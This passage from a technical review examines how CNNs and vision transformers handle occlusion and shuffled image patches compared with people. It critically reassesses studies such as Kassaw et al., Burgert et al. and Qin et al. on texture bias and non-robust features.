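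ViT-B's small loss mostly reflects its low starting accuracy. On the full test set, it scored 80.0% on unoccluded crops and 47.7% on the most occluded ones, a loss of 32.3 points. ResNet-50 started at a similar accuracy and lost about as much, falling 32.5 points from 79.3% to 46.8%, so global attention gave ViT-B no visible advantage. ResNet-50 and Swin-B lost nearly twice as many points on the full set as on the subset. The full set also includes small and blurry crops, so poor image quality may explain part of the loss there.

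### Does accuracy on whole objects settle the matter?

Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none of their models has an advantage specific to occlusion. Accuracy falls at about the same rate for all of them, so their accuracy ranking on unoccluded images predicts their ranking on occluded ones. If so, the way to improve recognition of hidden objects is to improve recognition in general. They add that the pattern is empirical and may not hold for other models.

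The full test set supports them fairly well. All 14 set-ups lost between 28.8 and 34.6 points between unoccluded crops and the most occluded ones. Swin-B lost a third of its accuracy and CompositionalNet about half, so whether the two degrade at the same rate depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a proportion of the original accuracy.

The results on the smaller subset are harder to reconcile with the conclusion. VGG-16 was 8 points ahead of ViT-B on unoccluded crops and 6 points behind when more than half of the object was hidden. ViT-B moved from last of the 14 set-ups to eighth. With 184 images per level, part of this is probably chance, and the full set shows no such rise. The benchmark also has no CNN that matches DeiT or Swin on unoccluded crops. The best one, ResNeXt-50, scored 81.1%, against 86.2% for DeiT and 89.1% for Swin. A ConvNeXt would have been the natural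 comparison.

Kassaw and colleagues also show attention maps in which a ViT attends to the visible parts of a half-hidden tiger, which they take as support for the adaptive receptive field that Naseer and colleagues proposed. The maps are selected examples, and the same architecture lost as much accuracy as ResNet-50 on real occluders, so attending to the visible parts did not lead to a smaller drop in accuracy.

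### Ranking networks with painted occluders

To test whether artificial occlusion can stand in for the real kind, Kassaw and colleagues painted five kinds of occluder over unoccluded crops: white boxes, black boxes, noise, zebra-print boxes and cut-out objects from another dataset. They ranked the 14 set-ups on each kind and on real occlusion, and then applied the Friedman test, which treats each kind of occluder as a judge. With $n = 6$ judges, $k = 14$ set-ups and $\bar r_j$ the average rank of set-up $j$, the statistic is

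$$Q=\frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(\bar r_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\Big)^2$$

If the judges ranked at random, every average rank would be close to 7.5 and $Q$ would be around 13, while perfect agreement would give a $Q$ of 78. $Q$ was 71.0 for objects up to half hidden and 65.5 for objects more than half hidden. The probability of values this high under random ranking is below one in a hundred million. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that synthetic occluders are a reasonable substitute when ranking models.

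The test rejects only the hypothesis that the rankings are random, which is easy to reject because VGG-16 is worse than Swin on almost any set of photographs. Five of the six judges are also synthetic, so agreement among them can produce a high $Q$ even if real occlusion ranks the models differently. The accuracies on the full test set show such a difference for objects more than half hidden.

| Network | Unoccluded | Real occluders | Black boxes | Zebra-print boxes |
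|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 46.8% | 54.0% | 40.5% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 57.4% | 26.7% |
| ViT | 80.0% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 15.6% |
| DeiT | 86.2% | 57.4% | 74.8% | 35.9% |
| Swin | 89.1% | 59.4% | 78.5% | 76.2% |

ViT ranks in the middle of the 14 models on real occluders but last on every synthetic kind, at both occlusion levels. With no more than half of the object behind a black box, it scored 36.7% and ResNet-50 scored 75.5%, the reverse of what PatchDrop would suggest. Kassaw and colleagues write that models move only one or two positions in the ranking, but ViT moves further than that, and they do not explain why. The fine-tuning of this particular ViT may be responsible.

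DeiT and Swin differ by 2 points on real occluders but by 40 points on zebra-print boxes. Zebra is one of the 23 classes, so the print on these boxes is evidence for a wrong answer, which may explain why some networks did so badly on them.

The size of the loss transfers even less well than the order. Swin lost less than one point when a black box hid up to half of the object, but 14 points when a real object did. Some of that gap may again come from the quality of the occluded crops.

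### Fences, leaves and snow

Real occluders also differ in how finely they divide the object. Kassaw and colleagues call an occluder diffuse if many of the pixels next to its own belong to the picture. If each pixel's neighbours are the four that share an edge with it, that proportion is $4s/4s^2 = 1/s$ for a separate square $s$ pixels wide. The proportion is 1 for a single pixel, 0.25 for a square 4 pixels wide and about 0.06 for a square 16 pixels wide.

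Swin was close to the human level on objects covered by solid grey boxes, even at high coverage. It fell well behind people when grey grids or slanted lines covered similar amounts of the object, and at the highest coverage the gap was about 9 points wider than for boxes. In another test, a regular pattern of squares between 1 and 16 pixels wide covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the image. The gap between Swin and people was large for squares 4 pixels wide or less and almost zero for 16-pixel squares. The human figures are rough because five people labelled 50 images each in each test.

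The researchers propose that fine occluders partly cover every patch, while large ones cover some patches completely and leave others clean. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that ViT-B's accuracy collapsed when the blanked squares shrank from 16 pixels to 8. It does not fully explain the results with 4-pixel squares, which match the width of Swin's patches and could have left some of those patches clean. In his dissertation, *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw (2025) added a small component in front of a ViT to filter out diffuse occlusion, and accuracy on such images rose.

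A study of military vehicles separates architecture from the grain of the occluder more cleanly. van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, used CLIP, a family of networks trained on images with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, with no further training. The 18 classes included tanks, troop carriers and self-propelled guns. All the occluders were grey: a wall that slides in from the left, six vertical bars, a grid of dropped cells, streaks of "rain" and "snowflakes" 1 to 3 pixels wide. Coverage rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. If $A_i$ is the accuracy at step $i$, their score is

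$$\text{NAUC}=\frac{1}{A_0}\cdot\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=0}^{19}\frac{A_i+A_{i+1}}{2},$$

the average accuracy over all levels of coverage as a fraction of the accuracy on clear images. A CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder and one with a ViT-B/16 both scored 34.8% on clear images, so the division by $A_0$ favours neither.

| Image encoder | Snow | Rain | Grid | Bars | Sliding wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
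| ResNet-50x4 | 38.2% | 32.6% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 60.0% | 54.7% | 64.5% | 54.5% | 74.8% |

The transformer's lead is 22 points for snow and rain and under 3 points for the wall. This difference helps explain the mixed results on real objects. PatchDrop scatters its black squares over the whole image, which resembles a fence or falling snow more than a car parked in front of another. It therefore tests the kind of occlusion on which older CNNs are weakest. Similarly, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that ResNet-50 performed better with one large hole than with many small ones.

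The score is less reliable for comparing networks with different accuracies on clear images, because it is the average accuracy over all levels of snow divided by the accuracy on clear images. When van Woerden and colleagues trained only a new final layer on a larger CLIP model, its accuracy on clear images rose from 55.6% to 84.0% and its snow score fell from 54.0% to 36.0%, but its average accuracy stayed at 30%. The new layer did lower accuracy at some levels. With 30% snow, for example, accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.1%. Fine-tuning the whole network also lowered the snow score, to 44.5%, even though average accuracy rose to 42% and the model matched or beat the original at every level.

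### A single solid occluder in a simulated kitchen

Ruiz and colleagues rendered their kitchen scenes so that they could change one factor and keep the rest fixed, whereas video crops with and without an occluder show different objects at different moments. NVD varies five factors: the object's rotation, the position of a camera that circles it, the camera's height, the object's size, and an occluder that moves across the view. For each factor, they measured how many correct answers from an easy reference view stayed correct after the change. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the top five predictions, because the table under the object is itself an ImageNet class and was often the top prediction.

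As the occluder moved towards the middle of the view, the share of correct answers that stayed correct fell steeply for both ConvNeXt and Swin. Ruiz and colleagues call Swin slightly more robust to occlusion, but its advantage was much smaller than the transformers' lead over ResNet-50 in PatchDrop. ConvNeXt was on average more robust to rotation and unusual camera angles, and usually better with small objects. Larger networks and more training data made both families more robust to every factor.

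Ruiz and colleagues also counted all answers that stayed the same after an object was added, whether right or wrong. Swin's lead grew on this measure. ConvNeXt changed its answer more often when the red die or the green block appeared, and sometimes a wrong answer became right, although the new object was unrelated to the class. They infer that ConvNeXt gives more weight to whatever is close to the object being classified. The comparison with the newer Swin V2 is unclear, since they describe it in their supplement as nearly identical to Swin under occlusion but also as less robust than ConvNeXt.

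### Occluders with texture

*OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) separated the information an occluder removes from the distraction it adds. It tested a ViT, pre-trained with DINOv2 and fine-tuned on clear images, on photographs of 196 types of car. Irregular masks covered up to 90% of each image and were filled with plain grey or with cut-outs of vegetation, rubble or smoke. The same masks harmed performance far more when filled with vegetation or rubble than when filled with grey, and saliency maps showed the network responding to the occluder. Smoke, which has little texture, did less harm. Tests with grey patches therefore underestimate how much leaves or debris harm a transformer. The choice of fill also matters for ResNet-50, for which black patches overstate the effect of missing content.

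OASIC deals with both effects in four steps:

1. Compare each patch of the test image with a stored set of patches from unoccluded cars, one reference image per class. Patches that match nothing in the set receive a high anomaly score.
2. Choose the threshold that best splits the scores into two groups, and paint everything above it grey.
3. Take the average anomaly score as an estimate of how much of the image is covered.
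4. Classify the grey-painted image with whichever of several networks was fine-tuned for about that much coverage.

Averaged over levels of coverage, the method's accuracy was 23.7 points higher than that of a network fine-tuned on unobstructed cars and 18.5 points higher than that of one trained on cars behind vegetation. The method is weakest at detecting the occluder. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 95.6 at separating vegetation from car when 20% of the image was covered, but only 66.8 when 80% was covered, which is when a good mask matters most.

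Grey masks work in OASIC because the method turns real occluders grey before classifying the image. Without that step, training on artificial occluders may not carry over to real ones. *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks* (2026) compares CNNs and transformers trained on clear images, on images with geometric shapes pasted over them, and on images covered by objects cut from photographs. Networks trained with the shapes remained vulnerable to natural occluders, and their pattern of results was less like that of 30 human participants. The preprint concludes that artificial occlusion is unsuitable for evaluating real-world robustness. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Kassaw and colleagues, unless it is limited to their narrower claim about how models rank.

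### Colour, and comparisons with people

King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, tested whether the colour of an occluder affects object recognition. They drew horizontal stripes across the objects in 80 ImageNet photographs, using black, a dominant colour of the object or a dominant colour of the scene. People saw a striped image for 150 milliseconds, then an unstriped one, and said whether both showed the same kind of object.

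| Stripes | Accuracy of 165 people |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0% |
| Black | 87.4% |
| Object colour | 87.1% |
| Scene colour | 85.5% |

Stripes of any kind lowered people's scores by 6 to 8 points. People scored about 2 points lower with scene-coloured stripes than with black ones, a small but statistically significant difference, and no lower with object-coloured stripes than with black. The older CNNs, by contrast, did worst with black stripes and best with scene-coloured ones, whichever way the stripes ran. ViT and MaxViT, a transformer that also uses convolution, showed the same order as people, though the differences were small, and Swin showed the same order as the CNNs. *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition*, a conference abstract by King, Aminoff and Leeds from May 2026, reported that ConvNeXt was about as robust to stripes as the transformers and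 that colour hardly affected either.

The CNN result agrees with the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues described. A black stripe has sharp borders that small filters respond to, while a stripe in the colour of the scene has weaker borders. Camouflage that misleads a person can therefore help a ResNet. ViT-B/16 classified 71 of the 80 photographs correctly under all stripe colours, and ResNet-101 classified 18. These numbers can't be compared with the human accuracies, because the networks had to pick one of 1,000 classes while people only judged whether two objects matched.

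Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, had 27 people and 24 networks sort ImageNet photographs into 16 categories through a mask of randomly placed circles, which left between 7% and 100% of the image visible. Several networks beat the people. Most of these had learned from images paired with text, and one had learned from more than 100 million images alone. Networks trained on fewer images lost accuracy steeply. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, so the networks might not beat someone who could look for longer.

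The mask again affected the networks' errors. Networks trained without text tended to answer "clock" or "bottle" whatever the photograph showed, and Tousi and colleagues point out that features of these objects resemble the circles. ResNet-50 had similarly mistaken black squares for crosswords and mazes. Networks trained with text made mistakes more like people's, such as taking a dog for a bear. Even so, the best two agreed with people about which categories they confuse only about half as much as people agree with one another.

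## Shuffling patches: transformers, convolutional networks and people

Shuffling cuts an image into a grid and puts the pieces back in random order. Unlike covering part of the image with black squares, pasted objects or leaves, it keeps every pixel of the object. A network can fail on a shuffled image because it relies on the usual arrangement of the parts, or because the seams between unrelated pieces interfere with recognition. Reliance on arrangement shows something about how the network recognises objects, while sensitivity to seams is partly a by-product of the test and varies with where the cuts fall.

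### Where the cuts fall

The usual grids have 2, 4, 8 or 14 squares along each side, which gives 4, 16, 64 or 196 pieces. The code that Naseer and colleagues released also includes a 16 by 16 grid, with 256 pieces, and two non-square grids. The 2 by 2 grid is a very mild test because four pieces fit together in only 24 orders, one of which is the original image.

The damage to a CNN starts in its first layer. ResNet-50's 7 by 7 filters move two pixels at a time, so they take 112 positions along each side of a 224-pixel image. Any single vertical cut runs through the windows at 3 of the 112 horizontal positions, and the same holds for horizontal cuts. A grid with $g$ squares per side has $g-1$ cuts in each direction, so the share of windows that straddle at least one cut is

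$$1-\Big(1-\frac{3(g-1)}{112}\Big)^2$$

This count excludes windows that cross the outer edge of the image, because they do so whether or not the image is shuffled. The equivalent figure for a ViT is the share of its 196 patches that a cut runs through.

| Pieces | Width of a piece | ResNet-50 windows with a cut | ViT patches with a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 pixels | 5.3% | 0% |
| 16 | 56 pixels | 15.4% | 26.5% |
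| 64 | 28 pixels | 34.0% | 67.3% |
| 196 | 16 pixels | 57.5% | 0% |
| 256 | 14 pixels | 64.2% | 100% |

ResNet-50 is more exposed to the seams between shuffled patches when the grid is finer, and more exposed in its deeper layers. At the end of the first stage, each window is 35 pixels wide. With four patches, about 30% of those windows contain a seam. With 196, all of them do, and each window away from the image's edge covers parts of at least nine patches.

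The share of a ViT's patches that shuffling cuts through rises and falls as the grid gets finer. The 2 by 2 and 14 by 14 grids cut only along the borders between patches, so each patch stays whole and only its position embedding is wrong. On the 8 by 8 grid, two thirds of the tokens mix pixels from unrelated parts of the image. Swin and ConvNeXt start from 4-pixel patches, which the first four grids in the table leave whole, although ConvNeXt's later filters do reach across the borders between shuffled tiles.

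### DeiT against ResNet-50

Naseer and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet validation images and found that DeiT models kept much more of their accuracy than CNNs did. DeiT's accuracy peaked when the grid had 196 pieces, the same number as the model's own patches. As the table shows, shuffling only moves the tokens at 196 pieces, while on the neighbouring grids it also damages them. A plot of accuracy against the number of pieces therefore doesn't show a steady loss of layout for a ViT, and transformers look best at the point where the test and the network use the same grid.

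To find out what position embeddings contribute, the researchers trained a DeiT-T, the smallest DeiT, without them. It reached 68.3% on intact images according to their code page, against 72.2% for the standard DeiT-T, and it tolerated shuffling better. Shuffling 4 or 196 pieces only reorders whole patches, which makes no difference without position embeddings, so the model's accuracy must stay at 68.3%. With 16 or 64 pieces, any loss comes only from damaged tokens.

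Naseer and colleagues conclude that position embeddings play only a limited part in giving a ViT the structure of an image. The drop of four points when they are left out supports this. But a network trained with position embeddings may still rely on them, even if a network trained without them does nearly as well. *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models* (2026) describes shuffling as having a dramatic effect on a transformer trained with position embeddings, and the figures from Qin and colleagues below show a loss of 26 points from wrong positions alone.

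The size of the patches matters too. Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-T with larger patches, which leave the network fewer tokens.

| Patch width in DeiT-T | Accuracy on intact images |
|---|---|
| 22 pixels | 68.7% |
| 28 pixels | 65.2% |
| 32 pixels | 63.1% |
| 38 pixels | 55.2% |

Tolerance of shuffling fell along with accuracy. The grid may again explain part of this. When the test cuts an image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 pieces, each token in a ViT with 32-pixel patches combines four unrelated pieces, while each token in a ViT with 16-pixel patches is one whole piece. In a ViT with 28-pixel patches, tokens stay whole under an 8 by 8 grid but not under a 14 by 14 grid.

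Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT models on stylised ImageNet, where texture is a poor guide to the class, and the models learned to rely on shape. When an image's shape and texture pointed to different classes, DeiT-S chose the class that matched the shape 93% of the time, close to the human figure of 95.9%. On shuffled images, the DeiT models did no better than a ResNet-50 trained on the same stylised images, and sometimes did worse, but they beat it when patches were missing.

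So a ViT can tolerate missing patches without tolerating shuffled ones. The stylised DeiT has the same patches, attention and alignment with a 14 by 14 grid as the ordinary one, so none of these is enough to produce the advantage on shuffled images. The most likely explanation is that the ordinary DeiT learned from ImageNet to use cues that fit inside a patch, and stylising destroyed those cues. But the stylised models also trained without augmentation, so they never saw the artificial seams of CutMix images, which could explain the difference instead.

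### Pieces that match the patches and pieces that don't

Qin and colleagues measured how much a ViT gains from the alignment by changing the size of the pieces. They used a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact | 84.1% |
| Shuffled in 32-pixel pieces (aligned) | 57.8% |
| Shuffled in 24-pixel pieces (misaligned) | 32.9% |

A comparable CNN scored 9.2% on shuffled images. The ViT kept a large lead over it even when the shuffled pieces did not match the ViT's patches, so the grid does not explain all of the transformer's advantage, though it explains much of it. Qin and colleagues suspect that the ViT's confidence on scrambled images comes partly from processing the image in patches that don't overlap.

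The drop from 84.1% to 57.8% comes entirely from wrong position embeddings, because each 32-pixel piece contains exactly four whole patches and shuffling the pieces leaves every token intact. The scrambling is also fairly mild. In the 384-pixel-wide images that Qin and colleagues' models take, about half of all pairs of neighbouring patches sit inside the same 32-pixel piece and stay neighbours.

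The further step to 32.9% is harder to read. With 24-pixel pieces, every second cut runs through the middle of a patch, so one row in three and one column in three is damaged, and

$$1-\Big(\frac{2}{3}\Big)^2=\frac{5}{9}\approx 56\%$$

of the tokens mix two or more pieces. But the pieces are smaller as well, so they also break up more of the layout. A shuffle with 16-pixel pieces would help to separate the two effects, because it separates all the neighbours and leaves every token whole.

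Qin and colleagues also compare these scores with human accuracy, which they assume, without testing anyone, is near the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Their examples do look unrecognisable at a glance, but the assumption is important to their argument, and people have done far better than chance when researchers have tested them on shuffled images.

### Twenty people and a dozen networks

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, ran the most useful comparison of this kind. They took 800 ImageNet validation images, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories such as dog, bird and airplane, and used five versions of each: the original, a 3 by 3 shuffle, a 6 by 6 shuffle, one with smoothed textures and one in greyscale.

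Twenty people each saw one version of every image, and four people saw each version. The image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a flash of noise that cut short further processing. Participants then picked one of the 16 category names or "not clear". For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category, and counted an answer as correct only if the right category received more than half of the total.

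The scores are relative accuracies, meaning accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. The standard ResNet-50 was trained with only basic augmentation. The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture but was trained with a 2021 recipe that includes CutMix and Mixup. CLIP ViT was trained on images with captions.

| | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on originals | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
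|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.9% | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 25.6 | 95.4% | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 |
| ResNet-50, modern | 25.6 | 93.1% | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 |
| ConvNeXt | 28.6 | 93.4% | 0.938 | 0.606 | 0.910 |
| EfficientNet | 30.0 | 85.6% | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 |
| ConvMixer | 21.1 | 87.4% | 0.920 | 0.437 | 0.815 |
| ViT | 86.6 | 92.9% | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 |
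| DeiT | 86.6 | 93.2% | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 |
| Swin | 87.8 | 94.5% | 0.924 | 0.713 | 0.906 |
| CLIP ViT | 86.6 | 93.6% | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 |

People and most networks lose little accuracy when images are cut into nine pieces and shuffled. With 36 pieces, people keep about three quarters of their accuracy. CLIP ViT matches them and DeiT and Swin come close, but the standard ResNet-50 keeps barely more than a quarter.

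People therefore still recognise the object in most pictures with 36 scrambled pieces, even at a glance. This doesn't directly refute Qin and colleagues, whose 32-pixel shuffle makes 144 pieces, four times as many, and whose networks choose among 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. But it does mean that a network that classifies a shuffled image isn't necessarily using something people can't see. *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations* (2022), an earlier comparison on small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection, also found that people beat three ResNet-type networks on every transformation except one that altered the colour channels. In one of the grid-shuffling conditions, people made no mistakes.

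The 6 by 6 grid does not align with the ViTs' patches. A 224-pixel-wide image does not divide evenly by 6, so the pieces are about 37 pixels wide and the cuts run through roughly half of a ViT's patches. DeiT's 0.730 is therefore more impressive than a good score on a 14 by 14 grid. Swin did nearly as well, although the algebraic argument about patch order doesn't apply to it.

### Training against architecture

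The two ResNet-50s have the same filters, strides and receptive fields. By the earlier count, about a quarter of the first-layer windows in each contain a cut when the image is shuffled on a 6 by 6 grid. Yet one network keeps 28% of its accuracy and the other keeps 62%. Shuffling disturbs a CNN through these windows, but how much accuracy the network loses depends on its training.

In the same table, ViT and DeiT share an architecture and differ mainly in how they were trained, and DeiT is 9 points ahead. ViT is less than 2 points ahead of the modern ResNet-50, a difference of about a dozen images out of 800. Most of the gap between the standard ResNet-50 and DeiT is therefore due to training, although a comparison of only those two would suggest that transformers are far better than CNNs at shuffled images.

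Training probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the networks. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 stayed near the standard ResNet-50, at 0.240 and 0.217. Burgert and colleagues take this as a sign that better training alone does not produce human-like results, and that a network's design or capacity may matter as well. ConvMixer cuts the image into patches in its first layer and then uses only convolutions, and it scored 0.437, which shows that cutting the image into patches is not sufficient either. The transformers in the table have about three times as many parameters as ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt, so Swin's 11-point lead over ConvNeXt may partly reflect size. Burgert and colleagues do not settle how much architecture and training each contribute.

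Other experiments also point to training. Lee and colleagues used Patch Mixing to raise ConvNeXt's accuracy on finely shuffled images by more than 20 points. ResNet-50s trained on shuffled images can also cope with them. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), they scored 99.43% with 32-pixel patches and 92.49% with 8-pixel patches, though the task concerned traits of image generators rather than objects.

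It's less clear what networks learn from the modern recipe. Burgert and colleagues suggest that stronger augmentation and longer training encourage a network to use a wider range of features. They also concede that some augmentations may simply resemble the test, such as Cutout, which blanks a square of the training image. CutMix seems closer still, because its collages have sharp, meaningless seams. A network could learn to ignore seams without understanding objects any better.

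Three features of the test itself limit how far the table can go.

The researchers picked the images that a pre-trained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and added a few by hand for airplane, knife and oven. This is why the standard ResNet-50 has the highest accuracy of any network on the original images. The selection also favors easy images with strong evidence for their category, so the scores may not carry over to harder photographs.

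Sixteen broad categories are also much easier to tell apart than 1,000 narrow ones, and a single ear or wheel may be enough to identify one. Burgert and colleagues partly address this with a test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, in which a ResNet-50 kept on average 24% of its accuracy per class under the 6 by 6 shuffle, close to the 28% it kept on the 16 categories. They do not report such a test for the transformers.

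The scoring also required a correct answer to have more than half of the probability, so a network that was right but unsure counted as wrong, and shuffled images make networks unsure. When Burgert and colleagues instead accepted whichever category scored highest, the standard ResNet-50 rose from 0.276 to 0.361, the modern one from 0.618 to 0.665 and ConvNeXtV2, an updated ConvNeXt, from 0.647 to 0.748. They describe the pattern as stable, and the large gap between the two ResNets does remain, but the order among the better networks may not. ConvNeXtV2's gain of 10 points is bigger than the gap between ViT and DeiT, and it puts a pure CNN within 2 points of people. Picking the highest-scoring category is also closer to what the people were doing.

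### The texture-bias claim revisited

Burgert and colleagues built their test to re-examine the claim of Geirhos and colleagues that ImageNet-trained CNNs prefer texture to shape. That claim rests on images such as the cat with an elephant's skin. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the standard score for them:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

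Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match each cue, and answers that match neither are not counted. A network that gives 64 shape answers and 64 texture answers on 1,280 images scores 0.5, the same as one that gives 640 of each, although the first has failed to recognise nine images in ten.

Burgert and colleagues object to three things in the original experiment. First, the style transfer did not isolate texture, because the "texture" of a chair, for example, still carried colours and bits of chair-like contour. Second, it spread that texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture class could be recognised from more of the picture. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also shows examples in which the texture cue works because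 outlines leaked through the style transfer.

Their alternative is to remove one kind of information at a time and measure how much accuracy drops. By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 does not depend especially on texture. It kept 80% of its accuracy when the researchers smoothed the textures and 83% under the 3 by 3 shuffle, which they treat as removing global shape. It kept only 28% under the 6 by 6 shuffle, which they treat as removing local shape. They conclude that the older CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts, and that this reliance was probably mistaken for a texture bias. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% depended more on local shape than on texture. Exceptions that depended unusually little on local shape include corn, guacamole, stone walls and zebras, which one would expect to recognise from a small sample of surface.

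The two removals are not equally strong, however. Burgert and colleagues checked them on 800 images, measuring texture by fine detail and shape by edges, on a scale where 1 means the altered image keeps all of the original. The smoothing filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 0.18 of the shape. The filter removes texture mildly and the shuffle removes shape drastically, so a bigger loss from the shuffle is not surprising. Shuffled images score 1.000 for texture, but the researchers cap the score at 1, so it does not reflect the extra edges that the seams add. They acknowledge that the block pattern may itself affect networks.

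BagNet classified ImageNet well from separate squares 33 pixels wide, which is another reason for caution. The pieces in a 6 by 6 shuffle are about 37 pixels wide, so they often contain enough evidence for the class. A standard ResNet-50 fails on the shuffled images either because it learned to depend on structures wider than 37 pixels or because of the seams between the pieces, and the shuffle alone can't show which.

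*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) suggests how both sets of results can be right. Images with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows, but not how much it needs each one on an ordinary photograph, where the cues agree. A ResNet-50 may label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, yet lose little accuracy when texture is smoothed away, because it can use the contours instead. A network's intermediate layers may also represent shape without that information determining its answer. The strong claim that convolution itself makes a network depend on texture no longer holds up well, because the same ResNet-50 gave very different results after different training, as Geirhos and colleagues had already found with stylised images.

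How much shuffling hurts also depends on what the network has to recognise. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the same basic recipe on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they rescaled the scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is the accuracy on intact images:

$$\frac{A_{\text{altered}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

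Shuffling lowered scores less on medical and aerial images than on everyday photographs. Loss of colour hurt the medical classifiers most, and smoothing textures hurt the aerial classifiers more than the others, since a field or a housing estate is largely a repeated pattern. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ordinary photographs of 102 kinds of flower also kept a comparatively high accuracy after severe shuffling. A CNN still works on shuffled images when small pieces of them are enough to solve the task.

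## Training on scrambled images: the argument that the features are not robust

It is easy to count a tolerance of shuffling as a strength. Qin and colleagues treat it as a symptom of a weakness in ViTs. Their argument runs as follows:

1. ViTs classify many images correctly, often with high confidence, after a scrambling that makes the images unrecognisable to people.
2. ViTs can therefore use features that survive the scrambling, and these features do not indicate the class to a person.
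3. A ViT that can learn only from such features does well on ordinary ImageNet photographs and badly on unfamiliar kinds of image.
4. The features are therefore useful but non-robust. They predict the class on familiar images and fail when the kind of image changes.

Qin and colleagues then conclude that ordinary ViTs rely heavily on these features and are therefore less robust. That conclusion needs a further premise, because the network in the third step is not an ordinary ViT.

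### Shuffling, rotating and infilling

Qin and colleagues scramble images in three ways, always in pieces made of whole ViT patches.

Shuffling is the same random reordering of pieces as in their accuracy tests.

Rotation keeps each piece in place and turns it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random, so about a quarter of the pieces stay upright. The image keeps its rough layout, but outlines break at the borders between pieces.

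Infilling copies patches from the edge of an image over those in its centre. The replace rate is the fraction of patches overwritten. An image of 384 by 384 pixels has 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in 24 rows and 24 columns. At a replace rate of 0.25, infilling overwrites the central 144, a 12 by 12 square spanning rows and columns 7 to 18. It fills the square with copies of patches from the remaining 432, which stay in place.

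Photographers tend to put the object near the middle, so infilling the centre of an image often removes much of the object and keeps the scenery. Shuffling keeps every part of the object but loses the arrangement. A network could still recognise a tench by the angler's hands in a shuffled image, or a boat by the surrounding water in an infilled one. The features that survive the two kinds of scrambling are therefore quite different, and evidence about shuffling does not automatically apply to infilling.

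### What a ViT learns from scrambled images alone

In the third step, Qin and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 networks only on scrambled images, each labelled with the class of the original photograph. They kept the baseline's recipe and settings, so only the training images differed. Then they tested the networks on intact images.

The network trained on shuffled images reached 79.1% on ImageNet, 5 points below the baseline. It lost 12.2 points on ImageNet-A, 17 points on ImageNet-R and 22.7 points on ImageNet-C images with the most severe Gaussian noise. Each transformation had several settings, such as piece size, and the published losses are the largest for each transformation, so they may come from different networks. In the table, the ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R scores for the shuffle-trained network are the baseline scores minus these losses, and the last two columns are calculated from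 the scores.

| Test set | Baseline | Trained on shuffled images | Share of accuracy lost | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.1% | 79.1% | 6% | 1.31 |
| ImageNet-A | 26.7% | 14.5% | 46% | 1.17 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.9% | 20.9% | 45% | 1.27 |

Qin and colleagues stress that the network lost about 45% of its accuracy on the harder sets and only 6% on ImageNet. The proportional increase in errors, however, was no larger on the harder sets than on ImageNet. The odds of a correct answer are a fairer measure because they treat right and wrong answers alike. They fell by a factor of 1.4 on ImageNet, 2.1 on ImageNet-A and 2.3 on ImageNet-R, so performance did drop more on the harder sets, but the difference is smaller than the accuracy losses suggest.

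For another purpose, Qin and colleagues trained an ordinary ViT that matched the shuffle-trained network's 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet. They trained it on ImageNet alone with RandAugment, which applies random distortions to the training images. It scored 23.0% on ImageNet-R, only about 2 points above the shuffle-trained network, and 7.2% on ImageNet-A, about half the shuffle-trained network's score. The ViT-B/16 that they trained on ImageNet alone without RandAugment scored 6.5 points below the baseline on ImageNet and 17.6 points below it on ImageNet-R. Neither network had seen a scrambled image. A loss of 17 points on ImageNet-R is therefore roughly what one would expect of a ViT-B/16 that is 5 or 6 points worse on ImageNet, whatever made it worse.

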